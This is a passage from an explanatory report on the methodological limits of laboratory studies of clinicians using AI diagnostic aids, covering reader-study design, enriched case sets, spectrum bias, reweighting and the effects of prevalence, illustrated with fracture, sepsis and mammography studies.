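# Limits of laboratory studies of human-AI decision making

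## How experiments with experts and AI aids are built

In laboratory studies of human-AI decision making, skilled people, most often doctors, make decisions with and without an AI system's output, under conditions that researchers control. A radiologist may look at an old X-ray on which software has drawn a box around a possible fracture. A physician may read a written case together with a diagnosis that a language model has proposed, or a pilot may fly a simulated approach with a warning system that is sometimes wrong. The experiments measure whether the aid makes decisions more accurate or faster, and how people respond when its advice is wrong.

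Both researchers and regulators use the results of these experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires makers of certain image-analysis software to show that clinicians perform better with it, and the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives guidance on how to run the experiment. Whether the same improvement appears in a working hospital depends a good deal on how the experiment was set up.

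### Readers, cases and the correct answer

Most of the medical evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians ("readers") interpret a fixed set of past cases, usually with and without an AI aid. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a 2023 paper on how the FDA assesses imaging software, distinguishes reader studies from surveys. Readers have to give an interpretation that researchers can score, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. A survey can show whether clinicians like a product, but that may have little to do with its effect on diagnosis.

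Experiments on AI-assisted radiology have few readers. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 of them in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* and found between 2 and 18 readers in each, with a median of 5.5. The cases usually come from hospital archives, and researchers choose the mix of easy, hard, healthy and diseased cases. This mix varies widely. Among the chest X-ray experiments in the review, one used 75 films with visible lung cancer and 346 without, while another used 118 with nodules and 51 without.

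To score the readers, researchers need a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for each case. For a tumour, it can be a biopsy result. For a fracture, it is often the verdict of senior radiologists who looked at the same image, and a fracture that none of them can see then counts as absent. Of the 34 experiments that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 12 relied on agreement within a group of experts and one on a single senior radiologist. The FDA advises that the people who set the standard not serve as readers.

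The aid is usually a finished product or a research model, but researchers can also simulate one. In a 2026 experiment, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that they believed were AI output. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand to produce a chosen error rate. This gives exact control over how often the aid is wrong, though hand-made errors may not resemble those of a real product.

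Other studies use vignettes or simulators. In a vignette experiment, the participant reads a written case description instead of viewing an image, then makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or which test to order next. Text is easy to alter, so researchers can give two participants the same patient but change one detail, such as whether the AI advice is correct. Simulator sessions, common in aviation, put the participant in a working replica of the workplace, where a scenario unfolds in real time and each action changes what happens next. Researchers can script an automation failure and record what the crew does. A session may include only one or two such failures, whereas a reader in an imaging experiment can make several hundred scored decisions.

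### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a reader examines 200 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased. If the reader finds 80 of the 100 fractures, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. If the reader clears 90 of the 100 X-rays without a fracture, specificity is 90%. A reader can always raise one by letting the other fall. For example, a reader who reports a fracture on every X-ray has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

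Because of this trade-off, researchers often ask for a rating as well as a yes or no, and use the ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity as the threshold for calling a case diseased moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case is rated higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. If three diseased cases are rated 5, 4 and 2, and two healthy cases are rated 3 and 1, the diseased case has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and rating every diseased case above every healthy one gives 1.

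A clinician, however, has to act at a particular threshold and either call the patient back for more tests or not. The FDA therefore recommends using an ROC measure for the main analysis but also reporting sensitivity and specificity, calculated from explicit decisions rather than derived afterwards from the ratings.

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present. If 7 in every 1,000 screening mammograms show a cancer, the prevalence is 0.7%. An enriched set has a larger share of diseased or difficult cases than ordinary practice does. For example, a set of 100 mammograms with cancer and 100 without has a prevalence of 50%.

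Prevalence has a large effect on the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, it is

Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)].

A reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in about 89% of positive calls in the enriched set, but in about 5% at a prevalence of 0.7%.

### Why researchers enrich

Researchers enrich test sets with cancer cases mostly to reduce the number of examinations and readings they need. At 7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a researcher who wants 100 cancers has to collect a little over 14,000 consecutive examinations. If half the examinations in the set show cancer, 200 are enough. If ten readers each go through the set twice, once with the AI aid and once without, the consecutive sample requires about 286,000 readings and the enriched one 4,000.

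A set of 200 consecutive mammograms would contain only one or two cancers, too few to measure a reader's sensitivity. Even with 100 diseased cases, the measured sensitivity of a single reader whose true sensitivity is 80% can easily fall anywhere from 72% to 88%, because the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points.

The FDA accepts this reasoning. In its guidance, it describes a test under actual clinical conditions but notes that low prevalence can make such a test impractical. It allows an enriched set of past cases as a possible substitute. It also permits a "stress test", which uses a set with more difficult findings than clinicians normally see.

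*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) illustrates the usual procedure. The researchers included all 129 eligible malignant lesions from a period of several years and randomly selected 129 benign ones. They told the readers about the even split and treated the predictive values with caution, since these depend directly on prevalence and would not carry over to a clinic. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend directly on prevalence, but they can shift if readers who expect a lot of disease interpret images differently.

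### Who gets the aid, and in what order

Researchers can compare aided and unaided work in separate groups of people or within the same people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, accepted both kinds of evidence. With separate groups, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the aid, and nobody sees a case twice. But clinicians differ greatly in skill, and with five or six in each group, a difference in average skill between the groups can easily outweigh the effect of the aid.

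Reader studies tend to use a crossover design, in which every reader works both with and without the AI aid and serves as their own comparison. If every reader also reads every case, the design is "fully crossed", which the FDA says gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. Because a radiologist may recognise an unusual scan from the first reading, researchers leave a washout period before the second. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but researchers do not always wait that long. Most of the washouts that Zhao and colleagues recorded lasted between one week and six months, but one lasted only two to six hours.

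If everyone reads unaided first, whatever they learn about the task in the first round will improve their results in the second, and that improvement will be wrongly attributed to the AI. Researchers can address this by splitting the cases in half and swapping which half is read with AI. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software for detecting visible clinically significant prostate cancer* (2023), each of 16 readers received 30 scans, read 15 with the AI and 15 without, and reversed the two halves four weeks later. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) used the same design with nine readers. The five cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) instead read 100 heart scans unaided and then a different 100 with AI. Because no scan was repeated,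 memory of individual cases could not affect the results, but the comparison requires the second hundred to be no easier than the first.

Some experiments have no washout period. The reader records an answer, immediately sees the AI output and may then revise the answer. Four of the 34 cancer experiments worked this way. This design is a reasonable model of software that clinicians consult only after forming their own view, but a poor model of software that shows its marks from the start.

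All these precautions serve internal validity, which means that for these cases and these people, the difference between the two conditions comes from the aid. External validity means that the result also holds for other clinicians, patients and working conditions. Statistical methods for reader studies partly address external validity by treating both the readers and the cases as samples and widening the margin of error to allow for the chance that others would have given a different answer. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* points out that this works only if the readers and cases are representative of their populations. These methods cannot account for a difference between the laboratory and the clinic that affected every reader and every case alike.

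### An ordinary example: FRACT-AI

FRACT-AI, a British experiment on detecting broken bones, is typical of the enriched crossover design. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan to recruit 18 clinicians, one junior, one mid-career and one senior from each of six professions, including emergency doctors, nurse practitioners, physiotherapists and radiologists. All would read 500 X-rays, half with a fracture and half without, of adults who had come to Oxford emergency departments with a suspected fracture. The software was BoneView, sold by the French company Gleamer, with which at least one author is affiliated.

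Besides splitting the cases evenly, the researchers excluded obvious fractures, defined as those with more than 5 mm of displacement or shortening or more than 5° of angulation. They based the proportions of body parts, such as wrists, hips and ankles, on a report on legal claims over missed fractures. Two senior musculoskeletal radiologists independently provided the reference standard, and a third settled their disagreements. Readers worked in a web browser, clicked on any fracture they saw and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They read the whole set unaided, then again with the AI a month later.

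Novak and colleagues note that the 50% prevalence does not mirror normal practice, so further study in live clinics would be necessary. They also note that three readers per profession are too few for firm comparisons between professions. The fixed order is arguably another limit, since any benefit of practice would improve the results with AI. They do not specify whether readers would be told the patient's symptoms or how the injury happened.

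When the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *FRACT-AI* (2024), was last edited in January 2026, it listed no peer-reviewed results. It had only a short summary of results that had not been peer reviewed, under the same title as the protocol, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*. Scored per case, the readers' AUC for fractures rose from 0.878 to 0.917 with the AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.5% to 85.5% and specificity from 84.2% to 90.9%. Reading time was about 43 seconds per case in both rounds. The software alone reached 85.1% sensitivity and 89.7% specificity, about the same as the clinicians using it.

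When the results are scored per image, however, the gain in sensitivity disappears. Sensitivity was 61.1% without the AI and 59.4% with it, a difference well within chance. Specificity still improves. The two scorings probably differ because one case can include several views of the same bone, and a reader who marks the fracture on one view may not mark it on the others. It is also unclear which scoring should count as the main result, because Novak and colleagues' protocol gives the primary outcome in one place as accuracy per image and per abnormality, and in another as sensitivity and specificity per patient. The summary also needs some caution because it lists 18 participants, while the registry entry gives a final enrolment of 16.

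The pattern also differs from the wider literature. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) pooled 17 experiments and found a much larger rise in sensitivity, from 73% to 87%, with specificity almost unchanged at 94% and 95%. FRACT-AI used different readers and a deliberately difficult set of fractures, and it is not possible to tell from its figures alone which of these explains the difference. Several of the same researchers have since begun a trial in working emergency departments, with a different product that hospitals switch on and off by the month. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

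### Selected cases, missing context, an artificial setting

Reader studies commonly simplify practice in three ways. First, researchers select cases for disease, difficulty or both. Second, they withhold information that a clinician would normally have and the AI does not, such as the patient's history or earlier scans. In 73% of the experiments covered by the 2014 review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, readers had no clinical information about individual patients. Researchers sometimes withhold this information for fairness. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology*, Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023) compared 204 radiologists with AI programs and left out complaints and medical history so that both sides worked on equal terms. Third, readers work in an artificial setting,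 going through a list of old images and knowing that no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

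## What choosing hard cases does to the measured effect

An AI aid rarely helps equally with every case. It may draw a doctor's attention to a faint fracture but add nothing on an obvious one, or give good advice about common illnesses but poor advice about unusual ones. The average effect in an experiment therefore depends on which cases the researchers include. A set of hard cases can make an aid look better or worse than it is in practice, and can even make a helpful aid appear harmful.

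### The case-mix formula

Case mix means the shares of different types of case, such as easy and hard, in a clinic or a test set. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes in accuracy that the aid brings about in each type, then

average effect = s₁ × d₁ + s₂ × d₂ + …

Suppose the aid raises accuracy by 2 points on routine cases, which make up 90% of a clinic's work, and lowers it by 6 points on hard cases, which make up the other 10%. The average effect in the clinic is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6, or +1.2 points. In a test set with equal numbers of routine and hard cases, the same aid has an average effect of −2 points, and in a set of only hard cases, −6. Each figure is correct for its own set of cases. The average effect is zero when hard cases make up a quarter of the set and negative when they make up more.

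Choosing hard cases can also overstate an aid's benefit. If a tenth of a clinic's cases are hard, and the aid adds 6 points on those and nothing on routine ones, researchers who test only hard cases will measure ten times the benefit that the clinic gets.

| Share of hard cases | Aid that adds 2 points on routine cases and costs 6 on hard ones | Aid that adds 6 points on hard cases only |
|---|---|---|
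| 10% (the clinic) | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 50% | −2 | +3 |
| 100% | −6 | +6 |

The formula applies to sensitivity and specificity separately. Replacing ordinary cancers with faint ones changes the aid's effect on sensitivity, but adding more cancers of the same kind does not by itself change it.

Researchers commonly select cases this way, and they often describe the selection poorly. The 2014 review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* covered 51 experiments. In 34 of them, researchers selected cases by more than whether the disease was present, and in 11 of those 34 they chose "difficult" cases. They explicitly described their selection method in only 18 of the 34.

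### Spectrum bias

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have known for decades about a version of this problem, usually called spectrum bias. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The FDA defines spectrum bias as a form of selection bias in which the sample lacks part of the range of patients for whom the device is intended.

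Doctors can define a disease by a threshold, such as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, so a test will often misclassify a person whose true value is 7.1 but almost never one whose true value is 12. The test therefore looks very accurate in a study that compares people with advanced disease to people who are clearly healthy, because few of them are near the threshold, and less accurate in a study with many borderline cases.

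Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in patients with cold-like symptoms. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A second study tests people in the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% based on the second's. Correcting for prevalence alone, as in the formula for positive predictive value, would not remove this difference because sensitivity and specificity also differ between the studies.

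*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reserves the word "bias" for a narrower problem. A spectrum effect occurs when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups of patients. It becomes a spectrum bias when the difference also changes the likelihood ratios, and with them the probability of disease after a test. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by 1 minus specificity. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in one group, and 40% and 95% in another, has a ratio of 8 in both, so a positive result is equally informative in each group, but a negative result is more informative in the first.

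Spectrum bias concerns the accuracy of a single test, whereas a reader study measures the difference between aided and unaided accuracy. If a set contains mostly obvious disease, both figures will be high and the difference small. Borderline cases lower both figures and leave more room for the aid to help or mislead readers.

### What makes a case hard

Severe illness does not always make a case difficult. A large tumour is easier to see than a small one, and a very sick patient may have only one reasonable treatment. Cases selected for severity may therefore be easier than those in ordinary practice and leave little room for the aid to improve decisions.

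Expert disagreement is a more direct sign of difficulty, but it also makes the reference standard less reliable. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the expert panel is wrong in a share e of cases, independently of the readers' mistakes. A reader with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, which equals e + a(1 − 2e). The measured difference between aided and unaided accuracy is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the panel is wrong in 20% of cases, a true gain of 10 points will be measured as 6. Panel mistakes can also inflate the measured gain, because an AI that learned from similar experts may share those mistakes, and readers who follow it will then get credit for wrong answers.

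Researchers can also select cases that another clinician has already got wrong. Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a study funded by CureMetrix, which makes the AI software they tested. They collected mammograms of 90 women whose cancer was visible in retrospect, although the original radiologists had not acted on it, and added 32 normal mammograms. Seven radiologists found 51% of the cancers unaided and 62% after seeing the AI output. The set was also hard for the software, whose AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.875 or 0.900 (the paper gives both figures) on the company's usual test set.

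The original radiologists had, by definition, missed all of these cancers. The new readers found half of them without help, which suggests that a miss is partly a matter of chance, though Watanabe and colleagues also think that the test setting and the many cancers in the set raised sensitivity. Comparing the AI with the original radiologists would therefore have been unfair to the radiologists. Watanabe and colleagues instead compared the same readers before and after they saw the AI output. But the 11-point gain applies only to cancers of this kind. If they made up 20% of visible cancers in practice, and the AI changed nothing for the other 80%, overall sensitivity would rise by about 2 points.

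Some researchers select cases by whether the AI is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had participants answer visual puzzles and law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Two of its three experiments used ten hard items, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, to give participants reason both to consider the advice and to doubt it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) showed each participant ten cases that the model had got right and six that it had got wrong. The researchers preferred this to training a worse model, whose errors and explanations would have been unrealistic. By contrast, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) used cases chosen to keep the AI's accuracy close to its normal level, between 76% and 88% depending on the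 dataset.

Choosing hard cases can greatly change the average effect. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy by 2 points on average, while one that is right 88% of the time raises it by 6.4. An experiment with many AI errors is good for measuring how people respond to wrong advice, but its average effect is weak evidence of whether the aid is useful. The FDA advises companies not to enrich a test set based on the device's own performance.

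A case may also be hard because several treatments are defensible, and researchers then have to decide which count as correct. An aid that moves doctors from one defensible treatment to another may appear to change accuracy a lot, even if patients would do equally well on either.

### A sepsis experiment with complex cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In intensive care, doctors repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first examined the quality of an AI's advice on these decisions, then how physicians used it.

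The AI searches hospital records for the 100 cases most similar to the current patient. It groups them by which of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment they received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. The researchers evaluated it on the records of 6,928 patients not used in training. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared under a different treatment, so the researchers estimated this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the AI would have recommended. They scored outcomes by survival and changes in organ function, and the AI's recommendations scored 2.97 higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

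The researchers then looked at complex cases, which they defined in four ways.

| Definition of a complex case | Share of patients | AI minus doctors, complex cases (95% interval) | Difference from all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments vary widely | 39.9% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83, significant |
| Abnormal values in many body systems | 21.1% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00, significant |
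| Many plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78, not significant |
| High organ-failure score | 26.3% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14, not significant |

The AI's overall advantage disappeared in three of the four groups. But all four intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that the AI was worse than the doctors in complex cases. There is stronger evidence that it did significantly worse in two of the groups than in other patients. When complexity was defined by the organ-failure score, which measures how severe the illness is, the AI did about equally well in complex and other cases. The definitions based on plausible treatments come from the AI's own output, so "complex" there partly means that the AI did not clearly favour one treatment.

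Sivaraman and colleagues wrote six vignettes based on real patients with complex sepsis. They recruited critical care physicians in the United States and analysed complete responses from 228. Each physician decided on at least four cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments, and had AI advice on all but one case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

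Five experienced specialists, who did not see the AI's advice, had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The treatments with the highest rating for a case counted as optimal, and each case had one to four of them. The specialists disagreed by more than three points on 28 of the 88 treatments and had to settle those scores by discussion.

Without AI, physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. The rate was 56.3% with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. None of the three differed significantly from unaided work, though the single recommendation came closest to significance (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The single recommendation did significantly better than options to avoid (p = 0.002), but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.049) in the analysis the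 researchers had originally planned, which used the full seven-point ratings.

Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. They did much better because they often changed the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with one step more or less vasopressor, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. But when the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Evaluating the AI alone would not have shown this, because it amounts to assuming that doctors do whatever the AI recommends.

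Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases because guidelines already cover straightforward ones well, so advice has little room to change those decisions. They also cite earlier interviews in which clinicians specifically wanted help with complex cases. They acknowledge that how the three kinds of advice would affect decisions in simpler cases is unclear. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether the AI would improve sepsis care as a whole.

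### The case for testing hard cases

Researchers still have good reason to test hard cases. If unaided doctors are already right 98% of the time on routine cases, no aid can raise their accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Even a very large experiment on such cases could find no effect from an excellent aid.

Mixing hard cases with routine ones also dilutes the effect. In the earlier example of an aid that helps only with hard cases, the effect is 6 points in a set of hard cases and 0.6 points in an ordinary sample. The number of decisions needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the ordinary sample would need to be about 100 times as large. Sivaraman and colleagues likewise expect any effect in simple sepsis cases to be too small to detect without an extremely large sample.

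Averages can also hide harm. An aid that raises accuracy by 1.2 points overall may still lower it by 6 points in the hardest tenth of cases. A hospital would want to know this before buying the aid, especially if mistakes in those cases are more dangerous. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether it leads to an unnecessary scan or a death.

The FDA permits stress tests that use difficult cases, but the cases must still come from patients for whom the device is intended. For example, the agency says a set with many small polyps may be appropriate for testing software meant to find polyps of all sizes. It also warns that selecting cases this way introduces bias. The results are good evidence about hard cases, but they can mislead a company or hospital that treats them as the effect to expect in everyday use.

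### Reweighting to the clinic's case mix

If an experiment includes some cases of every type, researchers can correct the average afterwards. They estimate the aid's effect separately for each type, then apply the case-mix formula using the clinic's shares instead of the test set's. In the first worked example, a researcher with a test set split evenly between the two types would find effects of +2 and −6, weight them by 0.9 and 0.1, and get the clinic's average effect of +1.2.

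In the American half of the experiment in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists at a time read chest CT scans from 330 people, with and without AI. The researchers had deliberately included early-stage cancers and healthy people with suspicious-looking nodules. With the AI, specificity rose by 5.5 points, from 57% to 63%. The researchers then took the cases from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large trial of CT screening, and reweighted them to match all the people in that trial. After reweighting, the gain in specificity with AI was 3.4 points, from 83% to 86% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.6 to 6.3).

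The benefit remained but was smaller, probably because a screening programme has fewer healthy people with suspicious nodules, and so fewer false alarms for the AI to prevent. The comparison is not exact, because the second figure excludes the American cases from outside the trial. Specificity changed much more than the gain did, so using the unweighted 57% would greatly underestimate how well radiologists perform in screening.

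Reweighting cannot help when a type of case is missing altogether. FRACT-AI left out obvious fractures, so its data contain no estimate of the software's effect on them. The sepsis experiment has the same problem with simple cases. Suppose the single recommendation adds 9.2 points in complex cases, the difference between 56.3% and 47.1%. Suppose also that complex cases are 15.9% of all cases, the smallest share in the table above. If the advice has no effect on other cases, the overall gain is about 1.5 points. If it subtracts 2 points in other cases, the overall effect is slightly negative. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

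Reweighting results to match practice can be imprecise when a type of case that is common in practice is rare in the test set. If a set contains 180 hard cases and 20 routine ones, but 90% of cases in practice are routine, those 20 cases determine most of the reweighted result. Its margin of error may be so wide that the figure is of little use.

The categories used for reweighting also have to capture what makes cases differ. If researchers reweight by nodule size alone, but chose the large nodules because they looked unusually suspicious, the result will still be wrong for ordinary large nodules. Researchers must also know how common each type of case is in the clinic, which is relatively easy to establish for nodule size and much harder for "cases that experts would disagree about". When a paper does not explain how its authors selected difficult cases, nobody else can reweight the results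 with confidence.

Even an overall figure from ordinary hospital records may not reflect the true case mix. In the retrospective sepsis evaluation, the AI's advantage was −1.43 where plausible treatments varied widely and, by subtraction, about 3.4 in all other cases. Weighting these by the number of patients gives an overall advantage of about 1.5, half the reported 2.97. The two figures differ because the method for estimating the value of the AI's recommendations gives more weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the AI would have advised, and such agreement was less common in complex cases.

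Finally, reweighting assumes that the aid's effect on a case does not depend on the other cases in the set. This may not hold if participants work differently when disease or wrong advice is common.

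## How people respond when disease or wrong advice is common

If half the mammograms in a set show cancer, radiologists may report faint shadows that they would pass over in screening. If the AI is wrong on half the cases, they may stop paying attention to it. Reweighting cannot correct for these changes in behavior, because they alter the results for each type of case.

### The threshold for recalling a patient

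Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Let M be the harm of clearing a woman who has cancer, F the harm of recalling a healthy one, and q the probability of cancer after the radiologist has seen the mammogram. Clearing the woman has an expected harm of q × M, and recalling her has an expected harm of (1 − q) × F. Recall is the better decision if

q / (1 − q) > F / M.

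By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the odds before anyone looked at the image, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more often such an image occurs among women with cancer than among women without it. To keep expected harm as low as possible, the radiologist should recall the woman if

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − p) / p.

The last factor is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.993 / 0.007, or about 142, at 0.7%. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the threshold is 0.01 in the enriched set and 1.42 in screening. If a woman's image is 50 times more typical of healthy women than of women with cancer, the radiologist should recall her in the enriched set but clear her in screening.

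Suppose a reader's suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in women with and without cancer, and its average is two standard deviations higher in those with cancer. With the costs above, the best threshold for screening gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%. The best threshold for the enriched set gives a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of only 10%. The AUC is 0.92 in both settings, because the reader's ability to tell the two groups apart is the same.

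Real readers shift much less than this. They may not know the prevalence, and they may also weigh errors differently because no patient is at risk in a reader study. But even a smaller shift affects what an AI aid can do. If readers in an experiment already recall nearly every woman with cancer, the aid can barely raise sensitivity and can mainly prevent false alarms. In screening, the same aid might find cancers that the readers would have missed.

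### Experiments on prevalence

Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and researchers vary how often the target is present. When targets are rare, people miss them more often and usually raise fewer false alarms, which is called the prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online experiment with images of skin lesions, describes the effect as largely a shift in threshold, but adds that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Stopping early is worse than a shift in threshold because people lose information as well as becoming more cautious.

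The effect is hard to remove. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried a range of remedies, mostly with baggage X-rays, and most failed, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An initial burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did seem to help. An enriched reader study is a little like such a burst, though usually without the feedback.

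Experiments with radiologists have often found no effect of prevalence on accuracy. In a 2003 experiment by Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 14 readers interpreted chest images at five levels of prevalence, and the original analysis detected no difference in AUC. The grant abstract on Grantome gives the planned range as about 33% to 2%, and the threshold in the formula rises 24-fold as prevalence falls across that range. The group's later analysis, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2007), found that the readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way that fits a shift in threshold.

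These two findings are compatible because AUC depends only on how readers rank the cases. *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019) found the same pattern more directly by comparing five mammography reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, that differed in prevalence and in the kinds of healthy cases included. AUC differed by at most 0.02, but sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased. This is good evidence for the FDA's preference for an ROC measure as the main result of an enriched study. It also means that sensitivity and specificity from such a study may not apply in the clinic.

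Some researchers have changed only what readers believe about prevalence. In two experiments by Warren Reed and colleagues, 22 radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal, or gave no number. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* reported no measurable effect on accuracy, but radiologists who expected more disease looked longer. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reported that radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on a normal image at the lowest expected prevalence and 17–18 seconds at the highest. Estimates of how much time an AI saves may therefore also depend on prevalence.

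By contrast, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues found in *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall* that radiologists reported too many lung nodules when patients' clinical histories led them to expect more disease.

Prevalence does not always affect people in the expected direction. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had radiologists and novices search for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%. The radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the others, while the novices missed all three about equally. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, specialists became more cautious about reporting one, but doctors without that expertise became more willing to do so.

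### Mammograms slipped into routine screening

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of the effect during real clinical work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the screening workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The images had fictitious names and records, and the radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The extra cancers raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours in a laboratory, where prevalence was 50%.

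The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A lower threshold probably does not explain all of this. In the normal model above, readers who start with the clinic's error rates and lower their threshold until they miss only 12% of cancers would recall about 42% of healthy women, well above the observed 27%. The radiologists may therefore have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory, but 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

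The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since it should have been higher in the clinic. They say a comparison that varied only prevalence would be impractical, because radiologists would immediately notice something abnormal about a clinic where half the women had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require too many readings.

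### An AI aid in a set with 50% cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI aid. The researchers took mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 without from a Swedish screening programme, along with the original screening decisions. Two of three radiologists read each case, and any case that either had flagged was discussed. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with Insight MMG, an AI product from Lunit. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

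| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

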